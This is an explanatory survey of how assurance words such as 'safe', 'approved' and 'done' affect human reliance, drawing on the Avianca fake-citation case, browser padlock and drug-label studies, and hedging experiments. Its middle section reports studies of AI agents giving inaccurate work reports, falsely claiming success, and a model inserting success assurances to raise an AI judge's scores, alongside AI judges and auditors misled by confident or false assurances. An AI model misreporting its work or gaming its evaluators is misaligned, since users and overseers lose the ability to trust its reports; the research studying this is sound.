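# How the wording of AI outputs such as "approved" or "safe" affects human reliance and responsibility

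## What does an AI output claim when it says "approved" or "safe"?

Artificial intelligence systems check a growing share of work before a person signs it off, from software changes and contracts to medical images. They often return the result as a single word, such as "approved", "safe", "verified" or "complete". These are assurance terms, words that indicate that the checking is over and the matter is settled. Usually a person, the reviewer, must still accept or reject the output before it takes effect. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and risk communication study how the wording of an output changes what reviewers do. Lawyers ask who is responsible for the result when a reviewer accepts an error.

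A well-known error of this kind came before a New York federal court in 2023, in Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline Avianca. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late, and Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched the reply with ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He asked for cases that supported his argument, and ChatGPT invented them, including captions, judges' names and legal reasoning. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the reply on 1 March without reading any of the cases in it. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion.

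Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were real and that he could find them through Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of American case law. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His affidavit of 25 May presented the answer as an assurance that had misled him, which suggested that he had asked before filing. On 6 June he declared that he had asked only after the court's order of 4 May, when the invented cases were already before the judge, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicions about ChatGPT. Castel counted the contradiction as evidence of bad faith and did not settle which version was true.

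The case is weak evidence that the word "real" had any effect, because Schwartz's mistake came mostly from his beliefs about the tool. He had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, but he testified that he carried on because he could not believe that the program would invent a case.

The case contains two kinds of statement. "Real" was a claim of fact that anyone with a database account could test. The databases held no such cases, so the answer cannot have been based on a successful lookup. LoDuca's signature, by contrast, was itself a certification. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court thereby certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support.

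### Five kinds of output

Suppose a company has an AI system review each proposed change to its software before the change goes live. The system could report a finding, such as "no known flaw pattern in the 14 files scanned", or give a probability, such as "3% chance of an exploitable flaw". It could make a recommendation, such as "merge this change", or give a verdict, such as "safe". It could also approve the change, which would make the change go live.

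These outputs go wrong in different ways. The finding is false if one of the 14 files does contain a known pattern, and it doesn't cover files outside the scan or uncatalogued flaws. The probability can be tested only over many changes, since about 30 of every 1,000 changes marked 3% should turn out to have such a flaw. The recommendation can be poor even when everything the system detected is correct, because the decision to merge also depends on how much harm a delay or a breach would cause. The verdict gives the reviewer only a conclusion, without the probability, the scope of the scan or the weighing of harms. An approval describes nothing, so it makes little sense to call it false. It goes wrong when nobody gave the system the power to approve, or when the system used that power badly.

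A risk score easily turns into an approval on its way to the screen. A classifier estimates the chance of harm, and a developer sets a threshold, say 5%, below which the interface prints "safe". A designer then replaces this with a green tick and the word "approved" because they look friendlier. The reviewer now sees the same output for a 4.9% chance of harm as for a 0.1% chance, and cannot tell that a threshold exists or who chose it.

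### Authority and acceptable risk

The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the standard account of performative utterances in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). A person who says "I name this ship" or "I bet you sixpence" does the naming or betting by saying the words, rather than describing it. Such utterances are neither true nor false, but they can misfire. If a passer-by grabs the champagne bottle and names the ship, the ship has no new name, because the convention requires a particular person to name it. Similarly, a cricket umpire can put a batsman out by saying "out", but a spectator who shouts it is only offering an opinion, because the call depends on the speaker's standing.

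Approving is an act of this sort. If the company has authorised its software to let changes through, "approved" on the screen is a genuine approval, made by the company through its software. If the company reserves that power for an engineer, the same word is at most a verdict. Sometimes "approved" just reports that a named person has already signed off, and that report can be true or false. An engineer who mistakes a verdict for a completed approval has some reason to treat their own click as a formality.

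LoDuca, by contrast, had the authority to sign but had made no inquiry. Castel held that a careless inquiry might only have been unreasonable, but that signing without any inquiry was bad faith.

Calling something "safe" requires no special authority, but the word leaves out how much risk is being accepted. William Lowrance, in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), proposed that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable. On that definition, "safe" combines an estimate of how likely and how bad a harm would be, which is a matter for measurement, with a judgement of how much of that harm is tolerable, which depends on who would suffer it, who gains and what the alternatives are. Two engineers can agree that a change has a 2% chance of breaking the payroll and still disagree about whether it is safe, without either having a fact wrong.

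Whether something is safe also depends on the conditions. A program that is safe inside a private network may be dangerous on the public internet, and a dose that is safe for an adult can kill a child. A reader who sees only the word "safe" doesn't know which standard or conditions the developer had in mind. They are likely to assume their own, and have no way of noticing if these differ from the developer's.

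### Reliance and its failures

Reliance means acting on an AI's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research in treating reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a reviewer with 200 items left may accept "safe" from a system they do not much trust.

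Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Older research on automation, which Ibrahim and colleagues trace to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997, called these misuse and disuse.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

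The table scores only results, not how the reviewer reached them. A reviewer who accepts a thousand correct outputs without opening any of them gets a perfect score. Ibrahim and colleagues used a stricter test when they had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They counted cases in which people relied on a system without adequate verification. The difference matters for assurance terms because a reviewer could stop checking after a long run of correct "safe" labels, and the table would not show the problem until a label was wrong.

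Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. People may follow the aid's wrong advice, or they may miss something because the aid failed to flag it, which is an error of omission. Ibrahim and colleagues list automation bias among the mental mechanisms that may explain over-reliance, along with complacency and the habit of letting a device do one's thinking. A false "safe" is especially likely to lead to an error of omission, because the reviewer sees no reason to open the item.

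Ibrahim and colleagues also cite the Avianca filing as a case of lawyers unknowingly including invented citations. That fits the March filing reasonably well, but automation bias is a poor description of what Schwartz did later. By late April he had read Avianca's brief reporting that its lawyers could not find the cases, understood that the court could not find them either, and failed to find *Varghese* himself. He still prepared an affidavit that presented the excerpts as genuine, and Castel found that he had consciously avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect.

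### How much risk a "safe" label leaves

A reviewer deciding whether to open an item marked "safe" would want to know the false omission rate, which is the share of items marked "safe" that are bad.

The chance that an item marked "safe" is bad depends on how common bad items are, as well as on how accurate the checker is. For example, a checker might catch 80% of bad items and clear 90% of good ones. If 50 of 1,000 items are bad, it misses 10 of them and clears 855 of the 950 good ones, so 10 of the 865 items marked "safe" are bad, or 1.2%. If 300 of the 1,000 items are bad, the same checker misses 60 of them and clears 630 of the 700 good ones, so 60 of the 690 items marked "safe" are bad. That is 8.7%, more than seven times the rate in the first case.

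| Bad items in the batch | Marked "safe" | Bad among those | False omission rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 893 | 2 | 0.2% | 89.9% |
| 5% | 865 | 10 | 1.2% | 89.5% |
| 30% | 690 | 60 | 8.7% | 87.0% |
| 50% | 550 | 100 | 18.2% | 85.0% |

Overall accuracy, the figure a seller is most likely to quote, hardly moves from one row to the next. In general, if *p* is the share of bad items in the batch, *s* the share of bad items that the checker catches and *c* the share of good items that it clears, then

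false omission rate = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*].

The same relation is easier to read in odds. The odds that an item marked "safe" is bad are the odds before the check multiplied by (1 − *s*)/*c*. For this checker the multiplier is 0.2/0.9, so the mark cuts the odds by a factor of 4.5 in every batch. The word "safe" conveys only that factor, and the rest of the risk depends on the batch. An item marked "safe" in the 30% batch has an 8.7% chance of being bad, which is higher than the 5% chance for an unchecked item in the 5% batch.

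The arithmetic assumes that the checker performs equally well on every batch. That may not hold when people are trying to get past the checker, as with web browsers.

### Reading past the label

Outside AI, much of the public takes drug approval to mean more than it does. Cherla notes in *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* that the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves many drugs on preliminary evidence, often with open questions about how well they work. In a randomised trial with 2,944 participants, published in 2011, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin tested explanations of what approval involves. According to HealthDay's *Many Mistakenly Believe FDA OKs Only Safe, Effective Drugs*, 39% believed that the agency approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

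The misreading affected people's choices. Workshop slides from the National Academies describe a part of the trial in which people chose between two drugs with the same benefits and harms, one new that year and the other eight years older. With no explanation, 66% chose the new drug. With a short note explaining that rare but serious side effects may emerge once larger numbers of people have used a new drug, 47% did. Some of the original preference was probably a taste for novelty, but the note told people only what approval had left unsettled, and it lowered the share choosing the new drug by 19 percentage points.

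The HTTPS protocol encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or alter it. It protects the connection but doesn't show whether the site's operator is honest, so a fraudulent copy of a bank's login page can have a valid HTTPS connection. In 2016, *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, by Felt, Reeder and colleagues, proposed that Google's Chrome browser mark HTTPS connections with a green padlock and the word "Secure", and Google adopted the design.

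Several years later, three other Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users for *It builds trust with the customers*. They asked what the padlock meant and gave a list of answers to tick. Most users (74%) ticked "the website is secure", and 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% ticked connection security alone. The researchers also showed each person a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. When the address bar showed the padlock, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 50% when it showed no icon.

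The 11% may overstate the confusion, because a list of plausible answers encourages people to tick several. Felt and colleagues had earlier asked 733 users an open question, and only about 3% wrote that HTTPS meant a site was trustworthy. But those users were mostly young, male and technically minded, so that figure surely understates the confusion.

Google removed the word "Secure" and the padlock from Chrome at different times and for different reasons. In *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, Schechter (2018) announced that "Secure" would disappear that September because users should be able to expect a safe web by default and need a warning only when something is wrong. The Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that a neutral settings icon would replace the padlock. Misreading was a stated reason for this change, though Schechter had not mentioned it for "Secure".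 9to5Google quoted Google as saying that only 11% of participants in its research had understood the padlock precisely, and that nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS and so displayed it too.

The padlock was once a fair guide to honest sites, but only by accident. Felt and colleagues recall that a valid certificate used to be too hard for a typical phishing site to get. Once fraudsters could get one easily, the padlock hardly distinguished good sites from bad ones, although its technical meaning had not changed. In terms of the checker above, the catch rate for fraud had fallen towards zero, but the padlock was still displayed.

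### Direct tests of the words

Felt and colleagues compared "Secure" with other words before choosing it. They showed Americans a mock browser page with a green padlock, changing only the text beside it, and asked them how safe the site felt, which threats it might pose and what they would do next. About 300 people saw each version.

| Text beside the padlock | Felt at least "somewhat safe" | Expected none of the listed threats | Would browse normally | Would leave the site |
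|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https" | 68% | 64% | 51% | 20% |
| "Secure" | 69% | 65% | 41% | 17% |
| "Safe" | 64% | 54% | 37% | 26% |
| "Encrypted" | 65% | 56% | 33% | 28% |
| "Private" | 60% | 51% | 25% | 28% |

The wording affected answers to all three questions, and "safe" was not the most reassuring word. More people said they would leave a site marked "safe" than one marked "secure", and more expected malware there (24% against 15%). Perhaps "safe" brings danger to mind or looks odd in an address bar, but the survey doesn't show which, if either, is the reason. It recorded only what people expected to do. It also had no version with the padlock alone, so it compares the words with one another but doesn't measure the effect of adding a word.

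A drug trial comes closer to that. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues gave people the same facts about a lung cancer drug, with or without the agency's official term "breakthrough". According to Fierce Pharma's *JAMA* report, about 25% of those who read "breakthrough" or "promising" judged the drug "very effective", compared with 11% of those who read the facts alone. Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* adds that 31% of those who read "breakthrough" wrongly believed the drug was proven to save lives. "Breakthrough" is more praise than assurance, but the trial shows one official word changing how people judge the same evidence.

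No known experiment varies only whether an individual AI output is labelled "safe" or "approved". Existing experiments with AI vary related features of wording, such as how confident the output sounds, or whether it recommends an action or reports a finding. The browser and drug results don't carry over directly either, because shoppers cannot inspect a site's honesty and patients cannot rerun a clinical trial, so both largely have to accept the label. A reviewer can often inspect the labelled item, so experiments need to measure how often the word "safe" stops reviewers from doing so.

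## How often do AI systems give assurances they have not earned?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and then reports on its own work. Developers often leave it to work alone and return to a report that ends in "done" or "all tests pass". Many read little else, though they could inspect every change. Researchers can measure how often these assurances are unearned by comparing the reports with the agent's log of actions, which is usually preserved.

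### Reports against the record

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from a random sample of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. One author compared the claims in each report with the log of the work that came before it, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it asserted more than the log established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

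Yang and colleagues decline to extend that figure from the sample to the whole collection. The developers had opted into public logging, which makes them early adopters. The researchers also could not settle some claims from the log and did not count those as unfaithful, so the true share in these reports may be higher.

Yang and colleagues examined which kinds of claim go wrong using a different set of cases, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. Of the 339 such claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported observations, 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong file or version. A few claims fell into more than one group. These cases over-represent errors that users notice, and a bug that comes back after the agent has "fixed" it is easier to notice than a wrong account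 of its cause. The true share of overstated success may therefore be lower than 69.3%.

In one of these cases, a developer reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables and said this ensured they would exist before anything queried them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged. The routine was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, but the log contained no evidence that the edit worked.

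Many of the overstatements start from a true finding but claim more than it supports. One agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a mock-up of the program it was meant to run in, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to a different branch from the one the developer was waiting on.

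After a developer challenged a false assurance, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57). The agent time excludes pauses while the developer was reading or typing. Developers spent no time correcting the false assurances they didn't notice.

Yang and colleagues also built a checker, FaithDetector, by giving the language model GPT-6 Astra instructions based on their classification. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each one with the earlier log, and returns a judgement with the relevant excerpt. It has no access to anything that happened after the report. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 60% when the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims.

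The published scores imply that about a fifth of these claims were unfaithful. Of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag, 3.3% were unfaithful (its false omission rate), compared with 9.8% for the plain request. The same researchers wrote the detector's instructions and made the labels, so an error common to both would not show up in the scores.

### What the other counts measure

Yang and colleagues drew the passages they classified from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That study covered 20,574 sessions and used a language model to extract every episode in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by claiming success too early. This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained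 a false report.

Between February 2025 and April 2026 these episodes became rarer per user turn, but the share involving misreporting grew. Tang and colleagues found no significant rise in that share when they analysed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. Part of the overall rise may therefore come from the spread of command-line agents, for which misreporting makes up 26.66% of complaints, compared with 20.36% for code-editor agents.

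*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the harder job of building or improving other AI agents to a customer's written requirement. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers checked 61 final reports against the coding agents' own records, which contradicted nine of them. In all nine, the agent had claimed to have completed the job, and the records contradicted none of the reports in which an agent admitted partial failure.

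Nine in 61 is about 15%, far below the 37% in SWE-chat, but this count was narrower. Wang and colleagues counted only claims of completion that the builder's own records contradicted, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence. A report can also agree with the records and still mislead the customer. Eleven of the attempts to build an agent from scratch ended with scores of 90 or more out of 100 on the two example cases the builder could see, but the finished agents averaged 9.9 on cases it had not seen.

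Simulated tasks allow a more reliable count of unearned assurances, because a program can check whether the agent did the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations in which agents from eight model families had to change a booking, issue a refund or repair a phone service. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures the agent claimed success in its closing message. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

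| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with a claim that the log contradicts or does not support | 37% of 435 |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer pushback that involve misreported work | 23% of 16,118 |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports claiming completion against the builder's own records | 15% of 61 |
| Advani | Failed customer-service tasks that the agent reported as done | 36% of 1,730 |
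| Advani | The same false reports, as a share of all tasks | 6% of 9,876 |

A reviewer who reads "done" also needs to know what share of "done" messages are false. If every successful conversation in Advani's data ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false. If some successes ended without one, the share is higher. It would also rise on harder tasks, as with the "safe" labels discussed earlier, because more of the claims would follow failures.

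False claims of success were much rarer where someone else could check the result. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could see whether the service worked, and only 3% of failures ended in a claim of success, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks. Advani treats the customer's ability to check as a hypothesis for the difference, because the telephone tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

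### Confidence words and accuracy

"Done" has no degrees, but models also use graded phrases such as "fairly certain". Whether these phrases match how often the model is right is a separate question from how people respond to them. A phrase could be useful even if the model used it in an odd way, provided the use was consistent. For example, if answers marked "fairly certain" were right 70% of the time across different uses, readers could learn to interpret the phrase that way.

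In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models consistently use phrases that express certainty or doubt. They gave seven models questions from seven datasets, including school mathematics, medicine and law, and recorded how often answers with each phrase were correct. Each phrase's accuracy was fairly stable within a dataset, and predicted its accuracy on new questions from that dataset with an average error of about 8 percentage points. The average error rose to about 18 points when the new questions came from a different dataset.

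Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between subjects, with an average correlation between rankings of only 0.21. A phrase that accompanied a model's most accurate answers in one subject could accompany middling ones in another. The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, so "fairly certain" answers were less often correct on hard questions.

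Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all of which are now old. The more accurate models used the phrases more consistently, which is some reason to expect current models to do better, but a trend across seven models is weak evidence. The study also used short questions with known answers, and answering these is very different from reporting on a day's work.

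*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) covers newer models. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had each model answer a question and state its confidence. Later the model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to withdraw it and say "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare how well the stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would give it to a user.

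Kumaran found that models' stated confidence was better at predicting whether they would keep an answer than whether the answer was correct, by 16 percentage points averaged over all the models and datasets. He measured prediction of correctness as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. He measured prediction of the model's decision the same way, comparing kept answers with withdrawn ones. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B, and Qwen 3 235B with and without its reasoning mode.

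A gap like this could arise without deception. Suppose a model's confidence is a noisy estimate of whether its answer is correct, and the model withdraws any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence would then predict withdrawal very well because it determines withdrawal, but would predict correctness less well because the estimate is noisy.

To rule this out, Kumaran used the probabilities that the model had assigned to the answer options as a separate measure of its evidence. He removed from stated confidence everything that these probabilities could explain. In the models without a reasoning mode, the remaining confidence still predicted withdrawal (a median of 64%) but no longer predicted correctness (49%). Part of these models' stated confidence is therefore a tendency to stick with the answer. The test is weaker for the reasoning models, because their option probabilities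 capture little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

A model's stated confidence is still some evidence that its answer is right, since every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. But asking a model whether it is sure, as Schwartz did about *Varghese*, is a poor check, because a confident reply is better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right.

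### Why models overstate

One proposed cause is that AI judges give higher scores to confident endings. Developers often use one language model to judge another's work, both to monitor agents and to provide training feedback. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service conversations and found them barely better than chance at telling false successes from real ones, even when they had the full task specification. For the three judges he examined more closely, a closing message that asserted success raised the completion score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task had succeeded.

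Conversations that end in a claim of success might also differ in other ways, so a small preliminary test is more telling. Advani took failures that the agent had admitted and rewrote the closing message in a confident style. The judges changed their verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

This shows that judges give credit for the wording, but not that training agents against those judges makes them overclaim. Yang and colleagues cite one case that comes close. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated results, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate. They also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive answer that ignored the question won less than 1% of comparisons, so a confident tone alone doesn't fool every judge.

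Tests that penalise "I don't know" may be another cause. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If the test instead deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and found that most of the prominent benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The benchmark behind Advani's data has the same feature, since an agent that admits failure and an agent that falsely reports success both score zero.

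Human raters may also lead AI systems to give unearned assurances. Developers commonly train models on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, so if raters prefer certainty, the training rewards it. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined such comparisons in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

The evidence for all three causes thus concerns incentives, and much less is known about how much each cause contributes to false reports by today's coding agents. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour working code and talk of completion over honest reporting, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues propose that evaluations score the report separately from the work, by comparing overstated, accurate and over-cautious reports on the same work. The over-cautious report matters because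 rewarding agents merely for avoiding false claims would teach them to say as little as possible.

AI developers already have written rules telling their models to report accurately. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty" among the rules in the February 2025 version. The rule on uncertainty was only a guideline, the level that users and developers can most easily override. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and to be honest about what they did and did not do.

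It is harder to establish whether models follow such rules when they report on their work. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s overall on the company's published tests of compliance with the Model Spec, but those tests cover only text conversations. The company plans to add tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

### Assurances passed between machines

The reader of an assurance is often another AI system. Some companies use a language model to audit code for security flaws with help from a static analyser, which inspects code without running it. The analyser may report, rightly or wrongly, that a necessary safety check is missing (an alarm) or present (an assurance).

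*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how auditing models respond to false assurances and false alarms. The study used pairs of functions from real projects, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and attached fabricated notes in the style of an analyser. Some flawed functions carried an assurance that the missing check was there, and some repaired functions carried an alarm that the new check was missing. The models could have refuted nearly all of these notes by reading the function. For example, one note described line 12 as checking a value, when that line only exited the function.

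False assurances lowered accuracy more than false alarms did. The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes about the same operations, and 64% when given false assurances. Detection fell by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, and by 13 to 14 points for two models in the qwen3.7 family. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and they raised it in some because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

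The models' written answers show that they scrutinized false alarms more than false assurances. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. When Liu and Gao had the same model verify each claim as a separate task, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could have caught most of the false assurances during the audit but did not check them. Difficulty still played some part, since proving that a check is absent takes more work than finding one that exists, and the model was more likely to refute all the false claims about a function when those claims were alarms.

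The pattern has exceptions. Kimi-k2.6 flagged nearly every function regardless of the notes, so neither kind of false note affected it. Qwen-plus disputed assurances more often than alarms and at first seemed unaffected, but false assurances lowered its score by 11 points on a new set of functions. The notes were artificial, and each model saw one function at a time without the surrounding program. A real analyser's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the effect in practice could be larger.

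Telling the auditor to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions that Liu and Gao used to choose among their remedies, but the gain on new functions was small and not statistically significant. They had more success with a separate step that checked each note against the code and showed the auditor which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

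## Do confident words make people accept wrong answers?

Several experiments have changed how sure an AI sounds without changing its answer. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people accept fewer wrong answers, but often fewer right answers too. There is much less evidence that adding confident wording to a plain answer makes people more likely to accept it.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

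In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 American crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot and presented as the output of a fictional AI search engine. Everyone could search the web. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four, so always agreeing with it was no better than guessing.

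In the control group, every AI answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

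In the control group, people's final answers matched the AI's 80.9% of the time and were correct 63.9% of the time. With first-person hedges, 74.8% matched and 72.8% were correct. With impersonal hedges, 77.6% matched and 67.9% were correct. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the control group on either measure. People without AI got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy lost by seeing the AI's answers.

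The effects on right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong gave the same answer as the AI.

| Group | AI answers | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Plain | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | Plain | 92.2% | 56.4% |
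| First-person hedges | Hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | Plain | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | Hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Within their own groups, impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of right answers by 12, while first-person hedges lowered it by 8 and 3. The first-person group did better overall largely because its members were also more sceptical of wrong answers that had no hedge.

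Perhaps people take "I'm not sure" as a comment on the system and "It's not clear" as a comment on the question. Participants' explanations fit this reading, as about 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the case for first-person wording is weaker than it appears from the headline result.

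Hedges seem to have worked partly by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Even so, they accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers, while people without AI gave the same wrong answers only 35% of the time.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A hedge should be more useful if it appears when the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They had 301 people read an AI's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

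With the models' default explanations, people overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they would rate the right one higher only about 59 to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out information about reliability that the probabilities contained.

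In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by the answer. For all three models, each step up in stated certainty raised people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations also raised these estimates, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when a low-confidence answer came with "I am not sure." In this subset, people's estimates of whether answers were right were closer to the truth, and separated right from wrong answers better, than with the default explanations. No participant used a system that chose its words this way.

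People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve in that subset. Most participants didn't know enough to do better than the AI. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to a reviewer who can reject it or pass it to an expert than to someone who has to choose an answer and doesn't know a better one.

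Confident wording can also make errors in an explanation harder to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly varied the tone of AI explanations, some of which contained reasoning errors, from hedged ("might", "seems") to confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). People were less likely to detect the errors when the tone was confident, while their reliance on the AI held steady.

### The cost of a misplaced hedge

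The clearest measure of the drawbacks of hedged wording comes from a puzzle game. A human helper describes a piece, and an AI (GPT-4.1) picks it from 24 similar-looking pieces and places it on a board the helper cannot see. The AI's messages often just repeated the helper's description. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed recorded games to 210 people in Britain, split into five groups of just over 40, and asked whether they would accept each placement, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction.

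| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

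For the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedged wording to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance of wrong placements fell by 21 percentage points compared with the description alone, while acceptance of right ones fell by only 5. A real system doesn't have the correct answers to guide its hedging, so this is close to the best result that hedging could achieve.

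In the more realistic fourth row, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when it spread the probability over many pieces. In the games used for the study, these probabilities were no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones. The hedges lowered acceptance of right placements by 18 points and of wrong ones by only 7.

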